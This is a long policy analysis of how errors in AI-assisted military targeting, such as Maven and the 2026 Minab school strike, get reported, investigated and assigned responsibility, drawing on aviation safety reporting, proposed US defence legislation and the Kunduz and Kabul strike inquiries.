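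The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and more checking is feasible for a building than for a missile in flight. The calculation also supports some of the case for speed, because software that finds the current and old images for the analyst might cut a 43-minute check to 20 minutes with no loss of quality. This becomes dangerous when a command uses the saved time only to add more targets.

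Witnesses presented the critics' side of this dispute at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. They said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses: one each from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and the Institute for Innovative Governance, and an ethics researcher from the University of Massachusetts Boston.

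The list includes no serving officer, Pentagon official or vendor, who might have defended current practice or said how long reviewers get. The commission also cannot write legislation. A week later, Democratic lawmakers told defence officials in a letter that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

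## Reporting errors: channels, duties and obstacles

Holding back a doubtful strike leaves the wrong entry in place for the next user. Somebody has to report the error to the people who can correct it, and they have to warn everyone else who relies on the entry. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 remark never reached the people who could have corrected the entry.

### What a report has to contain

Suppose an analyst notices at two in the morning that the map labels a combine harvester a howitzer. A message that "the map is wrong again" gives nobody enough to work with. A useful report gives:

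- the object's location and the time of the image
- what the system showed, including its stated confidence and the model version
- what the analyst thinks the object is, and why
- whether the object is on a target list, and how soon a strike could happen
- any other products that use the label, as far as the analyst knows.

An analyst who sees a grain header on a vehicle may be able to tell that the system has misidentified it, but not whether the fault lies in the model, the map or the link between them. If the reporting form makes analysts choose a cause from a menu, they will have to guess, and a wrong guess can send the report to the wrong team.

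Whoever receives the report has to decide how urgent it is and who should deal with it. If the error could lead to a strike before anyone repairs it, the receiver should phone the operations floor and have the target held before doing any paperwork. The receiver should then find out who else relies on the same output, because a smudge on one image affects one unit, but a model that mistakes harvesters for artillery will do so on every workstation that runs it.

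Other users need a warning about an error before engineers know its cause. A warning such as "Check every howitzer label in farmland by eye" is useful even if the repair takes a month. Because a warning may also lead people to distrust correct labels, it should specify the conditions it applies to and a date for review.

An analyst who reports an error should immediately get a reference number and the name of the person handling the report, and later the result of the investigation. Without a reply, nobody can tell whether a report is being investigated or has been lost. The analyst also learns from the result, particularly if the system was right and the object was a well-disguised howitzer.

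### Four channels

A person who notices an error can usually choose between several channels. The table describes them in general terms, and details differ between commands.

| Channel | Who receives the report | What they can do quickly | What they may leave undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The officer in charge of the shift, then the commander | Hold a strike; suspend the tool in the unit | Warn other units; get the software or record corrected |
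| Technical help desk | Support staff, who may work for the vendor | Restore a connection; pass a fault to engineers | Recognise that a small fault could kill someone; examine secret images |
| Safety | A safety officer with a line to an office outside the unit | Protect the reporter; look for similar events elsewhere | Stop a strike that night |
| Intelligence-record correction | The agency responsible for the entry | Change what the record says about a building | Find the copies; tell the people who train models on the data |

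An error has to be reported to the people who can correct it or limit its effects. If an analyst tells the help desk that the database still lists a bakery as a fuel store, support staff may close the case because the map is displaying the entry correctly. That report should go to the agency that owns the record. If a clinic has disappeared from the map because the nightly transfer failed, the analyst should tell both the help desk, which can restore the transfer, and the commander, who can hold nearby strikes in the meantime.

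Few analysts on a night shift will know which office handles which fault. A single point of entry would spare them the choice, provided its staff forward each report and check that it arrives. A report can be lost each time it is forwarded. If each of four steps passes on 90 per cent of the reports it receives, only about 66 per cent reach the end.

### How aviation collects its near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach clearance and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

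The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then invited confidential reports, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it.

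People who report errors give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing, and add the rest to a public database. They also alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards and publish a monthly bulletin of lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for someone who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

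Military units must report mishaps that cause injury or damage. US forces sort these mishaps into classes by injury and cost. Class A, the most serious, includes deaths, destroyed aircraft and damage above a set sum, and lower classes cover progressively smaller losses. The class affects how quickly a unit has to report and what kind of investigation follows. The services also collect reports of hazards and near misses, such as the Navy's hazard reports.

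Safety investigators can promise witnesses that the military will not use their statements to discipline them. If commanders want to punish someone, a separate legal investigation has to gather its own evidence. The promise helps investigators learn quickly what went wrong, but bereaved families may never see the frankest testimony.

Classes based on damage carry over badly to decision-support software, as three invented errors show.

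| Error | Damage | What it could have caused | Who else is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst catches a harvester labelled as a howitzer | None | The driver's death | Every unit using that model near farmland |
| The no-strike list fails to update for three days, but nobody attacks a missing site | None | An attack on a clinic | Every headquarters that receives the same transfer |
| A software fault makes a small drone land hard | A broken drone | Another broken drone | Units with the same drone |

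Only the drone would be assigned a mishap class based on its repair cost. Even a fatal strike on the wrong building fits the mishap system poorly, because a missile that hits the coordinates it was given has not malfunctioned. For decision-support software, the class should depend on the harm an error could have caused and on how many other users' systems have the same fault.

The military can adopt the rest of the aviation model more easily: people report near misses, the recipient has no power to punish them, and lessons go back to users. Hiding the reporter's identity is harder because a good log records who opened each image, and if only four people were on shift, removing their names will not hide them from their commander. Rules on what the military may do with a report would therefore protect people better than anonymity.

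### The House's incident programme

The US government has no comprehensive programme for reporting AI incidents, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed one for the Pentagon in section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The details below come from the subcommittee's text, which later amendments may have changed.

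Section 1501 defines a covered AI incident as an event in which an AI system does at least one of four things:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm of the first kind.

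The last of these includes near misses, so a report would not require actual damage. A covered vulnerability is a weakness or "systemic issue" in an AI system, or in a related component, that could materially affect a mission, compromise the system, create a safety risk or lead to unintended behaviour. Under these definitions, a model labelling a harvester as a howitzer could be an incident, and its general difficulty in identifying harvesters could be a vulnerability.

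An outdated record is harder to classify. If software correctly displays a wrong entry, a command could argue that the database is at fault rather than the AI system. The problem fits the definition of a vulnerability better, because the missing link between an analyst's remarks and the targeting database is arguably a systemic issue in a related component. An official who read the section narrowly could still reject the report. Adding a sentence that covers wrong or outdated data used by an AI system would remove this ambiguity.

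The defence secretary would name an official to receive the reports, put them into a standard form, look for patterns and issue alerts. The official would sort each report by whether it needs a response across the department, within one programme or locally, which suits software much better than sorting by repair cost. For department-wide and programme-level problems, the official would coordinate any repairs, new tests or restrictions on use. A department-wide problem would also need a written plan, and someone would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before people continued using the system.

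The programme would also have to give analysts timely access to logs and model information. But such access cannot recover records that nobody kept.

Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected disclosures. If a person reports in good faith, the Pentagon must not retaliate "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley's lawyers point out that this may protect contractors less than they hope. The protection is also weaker than the aviation waiver, which covers the mistake itself. Section 1501 would protect an analyst who reported approving a bad target from punishment for the report, but perhaps not for the approval. The clause restrains only the department, so a vendor's engineer would need another law for protection against the vendor.

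The subcommittee's text leaves several practical matters open:

- It requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline.
- It does not say who must report. Contractors may use the protected process, but it is unclear whether the reporting duty applies to them.
- It does not require anyone to tell the reporter what happened.
- It leaves alerts to the official's judgement, so other users of a faulty system have no right to a warning.
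- It offers no protected process to people outside the department and its contractors.

Wiley's lawyers also think that vendors may hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness becomes reportable. A central file of weaknesses would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Both concerns are reasonable, but limiting who may read the file and applying lighter rules to early prototypes would largely address them. Without such a file, each unit has to discover the same fault for itself.

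Another part of the subcommittee's package, Section 1512, would make user reports more important. It is meant to put new AI models on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, which would leave testers little time to find rare errors before users encountered them.

The programme had still not become law by 4 December 2026. The House passed a version of the defence bill that included it on 22 July, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. The Senate's own bill stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate fell short of the 60 votes it needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists the result as 50 in favour and 46 against.

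After the November elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) later described the talks as in their final stages and said lawmakers might attach the bill to a short-term funding measure. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards such a package on 3 December and said the text might come out that weekend.

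Until that text appears, nobody outside the talks can say whether the programme has survived. The Senate committee's draft proposed its own repository for failures and near misses, so the negotiators had to reconcile two similar proposals.

### Notices from AI vendors

A vendor may learn of a fault before any soldier does, for example when another customer complains. Two Senate bills would require some vendors to tell the Pentagon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described the other, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 8 October.

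The deadlines are nearly identical, which makes the bills easy to confuse, but they are different texts.

| | S. 4656 | Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Gillibrand | Jim Banks and Gillibrand |
| Vendors covered | Those that develop or provide a frontier AI model under a Pentagon contract | Those with AI contracts worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions |
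| Notice within 72 hours | Stolen model weights, foreign infiltration attempts, supply-chain compromises, tampering with data or safeguards | National security incidents, such as stolen model weights |
| Notice within seven days | Material vulnerabilities and concerning model behaviour | Material vulnerabilities and concerning model behaviour |
| Routine duty | Updates when material new information appears | Certify at least every 90 days that earlier information is still accurate |
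| Wider contents | Approval before high-risk uses; limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Vendors' security practices; voluntary guidance |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can copy the model. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models. Under S. 4656, the defence secretary would designate which models count as frontier models.

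Under S. 4656, the seven-day period starts on discovery of behaviour that Pentagon guidance lists, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. In Vincent's account of the later bill, it starts when the vendor discovers that the problem is material, so a vendor that took two months to reach that conclusion could still be on time.

Both bills are mainly about security. They might not cover a detector that mistakes harvesters for howitzers, because the error involves no theft or tampering and a small image-recognition model might not count as a frontier model. S. 4656 also covers previously undisclosed behaviour that poses a significant risk to the department's operations, so a vendor might have to report a serious pattern of errors in its language model. The vendor would first have to know about the pattern, and the evidence for it may be in secret strike records.

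Under S. 4656, a vendor's report would go to the under secretary for research and engineering and then to a list of required recipients, including the contracting officer, the chief digital and AI office and Cyber Command. The Pentagon would also have seven days to notify the armed services committees in Congress. The list does not include units using the model, although the secretary may add other recipients. A targeting cell could therefore keep using a faulty model for days after Congress learned of the fault.

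Another section of S. 4656 would help people inside the military report problems. For high-risk uses, including recommending targets for lethal operations, the accountable decision-makers would need procedures for referring uncertainty, odd outputs and significant incidents to someone else for review. The bill leaves the design of those procedures to the Pentagon.

Neither bill had become law by early December. In a Fox clip titled *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described reporting of insider threats as part of the defence bill. A June amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed voluntary guidance for vendors on the same risk. Neither the clip nor the amendment shows that the final defence bill will require notices from vendors.

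### An officer in each unit

Laws and central offices are little help to an analyst who does not know whom to contact about an error. CSET proposes that each unit have a responsible AI officer to fill that role. The officer would send reports upwards, bring new information into the unit and teach people how the tools work. If one brigade discovers the problem with harvesters, its officer could tell the central office, which could warn the other brigades' officers before the harvest reaches them. CSET also wants units to be certified regularly and to share performance figures with data scientists and testers.

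The role would need some independence. If the commander who wants faster strikes also writes the officer's performance review, the officer has the same reasons to stay quiet as everyone else. Military aviation partly deals with this by giving safety officers a second reporting line to a safety centre outside the unit. The job would also need a deputy on every shift, because a headquarters also works at night, and errors can happen then too.

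Britain has a related role at a higher level. Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's AI policy, large defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee how their teams manage AI risks. These officers can make a whole organisation take reporting seriously, but they are too senior and removed from daily work to answer an analyst's call about a single label.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch a system off. None of the six specifies whom a user should inform, so member states have to work that out themselves.

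### A survivor's claim from Barisha

None of these officers would take a report from someone the software had helped to injure. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near Barisha in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat was in a vehicle with two friends, on his way home from work at an olive press.

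Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected the vehicle after human observers had missed it, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand.

He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three men had been bringing coffee and pumpkin seeds home and had not known what was going on. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an NPR investigation the Pentagon opened a second review, but it never released the results.

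Maven may have made no error, since its task was to find vehicles and a vehicle was present. If the men were civilians, as Barakat says, the mistake was treating them as a threat, and a log of the detector's performance would still record a correct detection. The public record does not show what the commander knew about the men or what else the decision was based on.

The information was also split between people who could not compare it. Barakat knew who was in the vehicle but could not have known that software had found it, since Maven's part in the raid became public only years later. The military could look up how it had found the vehicle but needed witnesses to learn who the men were. Because the second review is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone combined the two kinds of information. A claims process should therefore ask survivors only for what they can know and leave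 the military to connect each claim with the logs.

A useful channel for outsiders would accept reports in the local language, acknowledge them, and explain any rejection. Someone outside the unit that carried out the strike would hear appeals. If a claim proved right, the finding would go to the owner of the software or record as well as to the office that pays compensation. This work needs people, and Centcom's civilian-protection team had lost nearly all its staff.

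An enemy could abuse the channel, for instance by reporting a barracks as a clinic, so analysts should check each claim before changing a record. They can start with the kind of satellite images that showed the Minab school's football pitch. A more basic limit is that outsiders usually learn of an error when the missile hits. Teachers at the school had no way of knowing that their building was on a target list, so they had nothing to report. The military therefore has to look for public information about a building before a strike.

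### Why people stay silent

Secrecy can block an error report even when everyone involved wants to send it. The help desk may work on an unclassified network while the image in the report is secret, or the vendor's engineer may lack clearance for the target file. The military could remove the sensitive details, as it could with shared logs, but the engineer will sometimes need the image itself. The vendor should therefore have a few cleared staff ready before a war starts.

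Rank is an obstacle to reporting because the person who notices an error is often junior to the people who have already accepted the output. Before the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, an officer's doubts about the target never got past working-level staff. A channel that bypasses the immediate superior helps with software faults, but it is too slow for a strike due in ten minutes, when the analyst must be able to tell a colonel to hold.

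Workload affects both the people who report errors and the office that receives the reports. A team with nine minutes for each target won't spend 20 minutes filling in a form. A button beside each label could automatically save the image, the model version and the user's name, and ask for one sentence of explanation. The receiving office also needs staff, though perhaps fewer than its critics would expect. Maven has more than 100,000 users. If each sent one report a year, the office would get about 400 every working day, and a first reading of 15 minutes per report would occupy 12 or 13 people full time.

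**Fear of blame** is reasonable when people report their own mistakes. Even Petrov, who correctly identified a false alarm, got a reprimand. Units can also fear blame. If a new rule protecting people who report errors doubles the number of reports from a headquarters while its software stays the same, a general who reads the count as an error rate will conclude that the headquarters makes twice as many errors and will ask its commander to explain. Section 1501 would require the annual report to Congress to state how many reports the Pentagon received, so members would need to understand that a low number can mean errors went unreported.

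The largest group of unreported errors may be those that nobody thinks of as reportable. An analyst who sees a wrong label, recognizes the mistake and moves on to the next image may not consider it one of the "AI incidents" the form asks about, because it caused no disruption. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, so they would have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current.

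An invented example shows how these losses combine. Out of 1,000 errors, users notice 300, recognise 150 as worth reporting, and report 75. Of those reports, 60 reach someone who can act.

| | Errors noticed | Recognised as reportable | Reported | Reach someone who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 150 | 75 | 60 |
| Nobody fears blame | 300 | 150 | 150 | 120 |
| Users recognise every error they notice as reportable | 300 | 300 | 150 | 120 |
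| Both | 300 | 300 | 300 | 240 |

With these figures, teaching people what to report achieves as much as removing their fear of blame, and is probably easier. Training could use short lists of examples from the unit's own work, such as a label someone had to correct, a record older than the building, a place missing from the map, or an expected warning that never came. The other 700 errors never enter the reporting system, and only random checks against an outside source would find them.

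## Finding the cause and deciding who is responsible

Once someone has reported an error, investigators have to find its causes, and someone has to decide who is responsible. The person who caused the error may not be the person responsible for it. For example, an analyst may have caused a wrongful strike by leaving a record unchanged for years, while the commander who ordered the strike without a fresh check is responsible for it. Published accounts explain much of how the Minab school stayed on a target list, but the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

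### Tracing an error to its cause

Suppose a missile kills the driver of a combine harvester that software had labelled a howitzer. Investigators could trace the error in five steps.

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the drone image, the logs, the model version and its settings, the databases and the no-strike list before anyone repairs them. An engineer who installs a better model that afternoon may otherwise destroy the only evidence of what the old one did.
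2. Rebuild what each person saw. The analyst may have had the image, the label and a confidence of 88 per cent, while the commander had only a line in a ranked list. Logs are better evidence of this than memory. Members of the Vincennes crew remembered a descending aircraft, although the ship's data tapes showed it climbing.
3. Work backwards to the first wrong entry. If the target file and the map both list a howitzer but the original image clearly shows a harvester, the error probably began with the detector.
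4. Rerun the system with the suspect input changed. Engineers could edit the image so that the harvester's unloading pipe is folded away. If the howitzer label disappears, the pipe probably misled the model.
5. Examine each later safeguard. Find out whether anyone performed the check, what information they had, and whether a competent person could have caught the error with it.

If a database still lists a bakery as a fuel store, the outdated record is the first cause of the error, and the reviewer's failure to catch it is a failed safeguard. Investigators could replay the decision, changing the record and the reviewer's information one at a time to see how each affected the outcome.

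| Record | Reviewer's information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Target file only | Strike |
| Outdated | Target file and a recent street photograph | Reviewer stops the strike |
| Corrected | Target file only | Nobody proposes the bakery |
| Corrected | Target file and a recent street photograph | Nobody proposes the bakery |

The outdated record is the first cause, because without it nobody would have proposed the bakery as a target. The review then failed because the photograph was missing. Either an up-to-date record or the photograph would have prevented the strike, so investigators cannot sensibly assign 60 per cent of the cause to the record and 40 per cent to the reviewer.

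Changing one thing at a time when replaying a decision can also mislead. If two teams reviewed the same outdated file, removing either team from the replay makes no difference, and an investigator might conclude that review was useless. Giving one team a current photograph in the replay would show that a review using a separate source could have stopped the strike.

### Why a language model may not repeat its answer

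Investigators who rerun a request to a language model can get a different answer, because of the same random word choices and rounding differences that make the model hard to test. They may also be unable to recreate the request, since the answer could have depended on earlier messages in the conversation, hidden instructions from the vendor, and documents the software retrieved from a database that has since changed. The vendor may also have withdrawn the version of the model that gave the answer.

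The log has to contain the original answer and everything the model received. A correct answer on a rerun doesn't rule out a fault in the model, which may give a wrong answer only some of the time. Asking the model to explain its earlier answer doesn't help much either, because it will write new text that may be plausible without describing how the first answer arose.

Repeated runs can still give useful evidence. Suppose a model summarised a target file and left out an analyst's remark on the last page. Investigators run the same request 100 times, and the model omits the remark in 40 of them. They move the remark to the first page, and it omits the remark in only 10. If *p*₁ is the omission rate with the original file and *p*₀ the rate with the changed one, the share of omissions due to the remark's position is

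(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 75 per cent.

This assumes that moving the remark forward never causes an omission. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone gives a range of roughly 53 to 87 per cent. The result would support a finding that the remark's position more likely than not caused the original omission, but it would fall well short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court would need.

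### Four kinds of inquiry

The US military can examine the same strike in several ways, each with its own purpose and rules.

| Inquiry | Main purpose | Who runs it | What the public usually learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Prevent another accident | A safety board, often with members from outside the unit | Basic facts, but not protected witness statements |
| Command investigation | Tell a commander what happened, and sometimes recommend discipline | An officer whom the commander appoints | Whatever the command releases, often with parts blacked out |
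| Civilian-harm assessment | Decide whether an operation probably harmed civilians | Staff of the command that ran the operation | Whether the military accepts the claim, and a number of casualties |
| Criminal inquiry | Decide whether a person committed an offence | Military criminal investigators and prosecutors | Little before charges, but more at a trial |

Safety investigators depend on a promise to witnesses that their statements will be protected, while criminal investigators must warn suspects of their rights and collect admissible evidence. If one team did both jobs, witnesses would stop trusting the promise and a court might reject the evidence.

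The purpose of an investigation limits its findings, as an Army inquiry into an attack on American troops shows. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to the Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, an official said the inquiry had sought the facts and circumstances of the attack, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The investigators recommended no discipline. In a heavily redacted report of almost 400 pages, they concluded that the Army made every effort to prevent deaths and injuries, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

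Statements in the same file support a different conclusion. In the Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'*, soldiers say they asked for counter-drone equipment before the attack and did not get it. One said the Army had called a counter-drone system "not a priority" for the site. US Army Central, which started the inquiry, was also responsible for Army forces in the region. An outside investigator would have had less reason to avoid criticising that command, though they might have reached the same verdict.

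*Mistakes in War* (2024) identifies similar problems in American inquiries into civilian deaths. Investigators rely too much on poor video, work from incomplete strike logs and fail to consider new credible information. Units investigate themselves, and investigators neglect public sources. At Minab, investigators who neglected public sources would have missed the school's own website.

A general from outside Centcom led the Minab inquiry, but his findings then went back to Centcom for review. According to The Straits Times, the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. Under that wording, the Pentagon could delay the deadline by not declaring the investigation finished, and the committee could receive the report without the public seeing it. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the report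 had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way.

### US civilian-harm policy

In August 2022, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It followed a mistaken drone strike in Kabul a year earlier and press investigations into civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. In December 2023, Instruction 3000.17 turned much of the plan into standing Pentagon policy.

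The policy covers reviews of planned targets, like the one Centcom's team never did at Minab, as well as what happens after a strike. Staff are supposed to examine reports of harm, including those from aid groups and journalists, and assess whether the operation more likely than not harmed civilians. If so, commanders can acknowledge the harm, offer payments and pass on lessons to other units.

A finding of civilian harm does not mean that anyone broke the law, since a lawful attack on a launcher can kill a passer-by. An attack can also be unlawful even if it harms nobody. Because a finding of harm requires less proof than punishment does, it is easier to acknowledge harm when there is too little evidence to punish anyone.

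ProPublica's Hannah Allam reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The administration also fired inspectors general, who might otherwise have provided outside scrutiny. Congress had written the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre into law in 2022, so Hegseth could cut its staff but not repeal its legal basis. Cutting staff did not by itself cancel Instruction 3000.17, but a written duty to assess harm achieves little without people to carry it out.

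Some of the work continues. In August 2026 the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excluded deaths from attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Centcom also held a symposium of experts on civilian harm that October. The symposium may improve later procedures, but it cannot replace the reviewers who were missing before the attack on Minab.

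### The Kunduz hospital strike, 2015

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had given the US military its coordinates. American special forces had meant to support Afghan troops against a different building, a Taliban-held intelligence headquarters roughly 400 metres away.

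General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, summarised the military inquiry that November, and Centcom published a redacted version in April 2016. Several failures contributed to the incident.

| What went wrong | Effect | What could still have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The gunship took off early for an emergency, without a full briefing or the no-strike list | The crew did not know the hospital was there | Headquarters had the list |
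| The aircraft's data link failed | Headquarters could not send files or watch the crew's video | Both sides still had voice radio |
| The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved to a wider orbit | The correct coordinates directed the sensors to an open field | The crew could enter the coordinates again from closer in |
| The crew searched by eye for a building that matched a spoken description | They chose the hospital, a large building near the field | Nobody was fighting from the hospital |
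| The crew radioed the hospital's coordinates about a minute before firing | Headquarters did not match them to the no-strike list | Someone could have compared the two locations |

The misdirected sensors started the search that led the crew to the wrong building, but they do not explain why the attack went ahead. When the gunship returned to a closer orbit, the same coordinates pointed correctly to the intelligence headquarters, but the crew kept to the building they had already chosen. Investigators who only retested the equipment would have found a real fault but missed the crew's later chance to correct the mistake.

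MSF called a US officer about 12 minutes after the firing began. Headquarters understood what was happening some 17 minutes later, after the gunship had stopped firing. MSF had reliable information, but its message did not reach the crew in time to shorten the attack.

The inquiry found that some personnel had broken their rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It concluded that this was not a war crime because they had not intended to hit a hospital. Centcom disciplined 16 people, including a general. One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, while others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. None faced criminal charges. MSF called for an independent international inquiry, partly because the military had investigated itself, but no such inquiry took place.

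People other than those who fired were also disciplined, but this did much less to establish who should answer for an aircraft whose data link failed or for a procedure that let a crew leave without a current no-strike list. The officials responsible for the equipment and procedures made their decisions earlier, and no single one of those decisions made the hospital the target.

### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

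On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The strike team had followed a white Toyota for hours and believed its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. He worked for an American aid organisation. The team had probably mistaken water containers for explosives.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike. He had played no part in it but belonged to the same department as those who had. In November 2021 he reported that the strike had not violated the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief. That December Austin accepted senior commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

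The crew in Kunduz had the correct coordinates and could have compared them with the building in their sights. In Kabul, the team had live video but misread ordinary movements because it already suspected the driver. Investigators could have shown the same video to analysts who did not know about the suspicion and asked them what the driver was doing, since rerunning the equipment would have revealed little.

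The difference in discipline has a reasonable explanation if the Kunduz personnel broke rules and the Kabul team followed them. But a careless process can lead to an honest mistake, so calling the Kabul strike one leaves open whether someone should have slowed it down. Said recommended that future strike teams include someone whose job is to challenge their assumptions, and the wider policy changes followed in 2022, but families could see these changes without seeing anyone held responsible for the deaths.

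### When a mistake breaks the law

Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including the military situation. If attackers doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume it is not. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

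Investigators have to judge responsibility by what people knew or could reasonably have found out before the attack, so they should not blame a commander for failing to act on a photograph taken the next day. At Minab, though, years-old commercial images and the school's website contained useful evidence. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch argued in *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) that the United States had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody had meant to hit a school.

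Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) raises questions for the inquiry and adds that Iran may have breached its own duty to protect civilians by placing a school beside a base. That could make Iran responsible too, but the attacker would still have had a duty to check the building.

An article on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog argues that when AI is part of targeting, the duty to verify should include steps to ensure the system is accurate and reliable. A commander could not retest Maven before every strike, so most of that work would fall on the officials who approve such a system. The commander could still ask which checks the software performs. In the Minab case, a commander who asked might have learned that some staff expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence.

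A breach of the duty to verify is not automatically a crime. Rona's *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) distinguishes violations of the law of armed conflict from war crimes. A person who sincerely believes a school is a barracks does not intend to attack a school. In US military law, an honest mistake is a defence to an offence that requires intent or knowledge of a particular fact, even if the mistake was unreasonable. For many other offences, the mistake must also be reasonable.

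The hardest cases involve recklessness, when someone knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a reckless attack may still be criminal. Lawyers disagree about how widely this holds, because treaties and national laws define the required mental state differently. *Mistakes in War* considers reforms to US law that would address recklessness directly.

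Neglect of duty may be easier to prove. *Minab Revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) quotes a proposal to use Article 92 of the US military code, which covers dereliction of duty. Prosecutors would have to prove that an officer had a duty and culpably neglected it, but not that the officer meant to hit a school. Proving a duty is difficult because the targeting doctrine calls vetting optional. Civilian-harm reviews were not mandatory either, but they had become routine, and US military law also recognises duties that arise from the custom of a service.

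Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine, called command responsibility, applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so it does not cover honest mistakes that are not offences. Commanders are still directly responsible for their own decisions to order a strike.

### Who can answer for what

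Several people and organisations can be responsible for one strike without dividing a fixed amount of blame between them.

| Party | What they may have to answer for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Violations by its armed forces, including compensation for victims | It may deny responsibility or refuse to accept a court's jurisdiction |
| The commander | Ordering an attack without feasible checks; failing to prevent or punish crimes | Proving what the commander knew and had time to check |
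| The operator | Ignoring contrary evidence or breaking an order | The operator may have seen only the system's version of events |
| The official who fielded the system | Releasing it without adequate tests, training or limits on use | The decision may have come years before the strike |
| The vendor | Breaking the contract, supplying a defective product or failing to warn of a known danger | Legal defences for military contractors, and secrecy |

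A state whose armed forces violate the law owes reparation even when the mistake arose from the work of dozens of people and no single soldier can be found guilty. That obligation does not guarantee payment. After Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Iran Air Flight 655, the US agreed in a 1996 settlement to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran has called for full compensation for the victims of the 2026 attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

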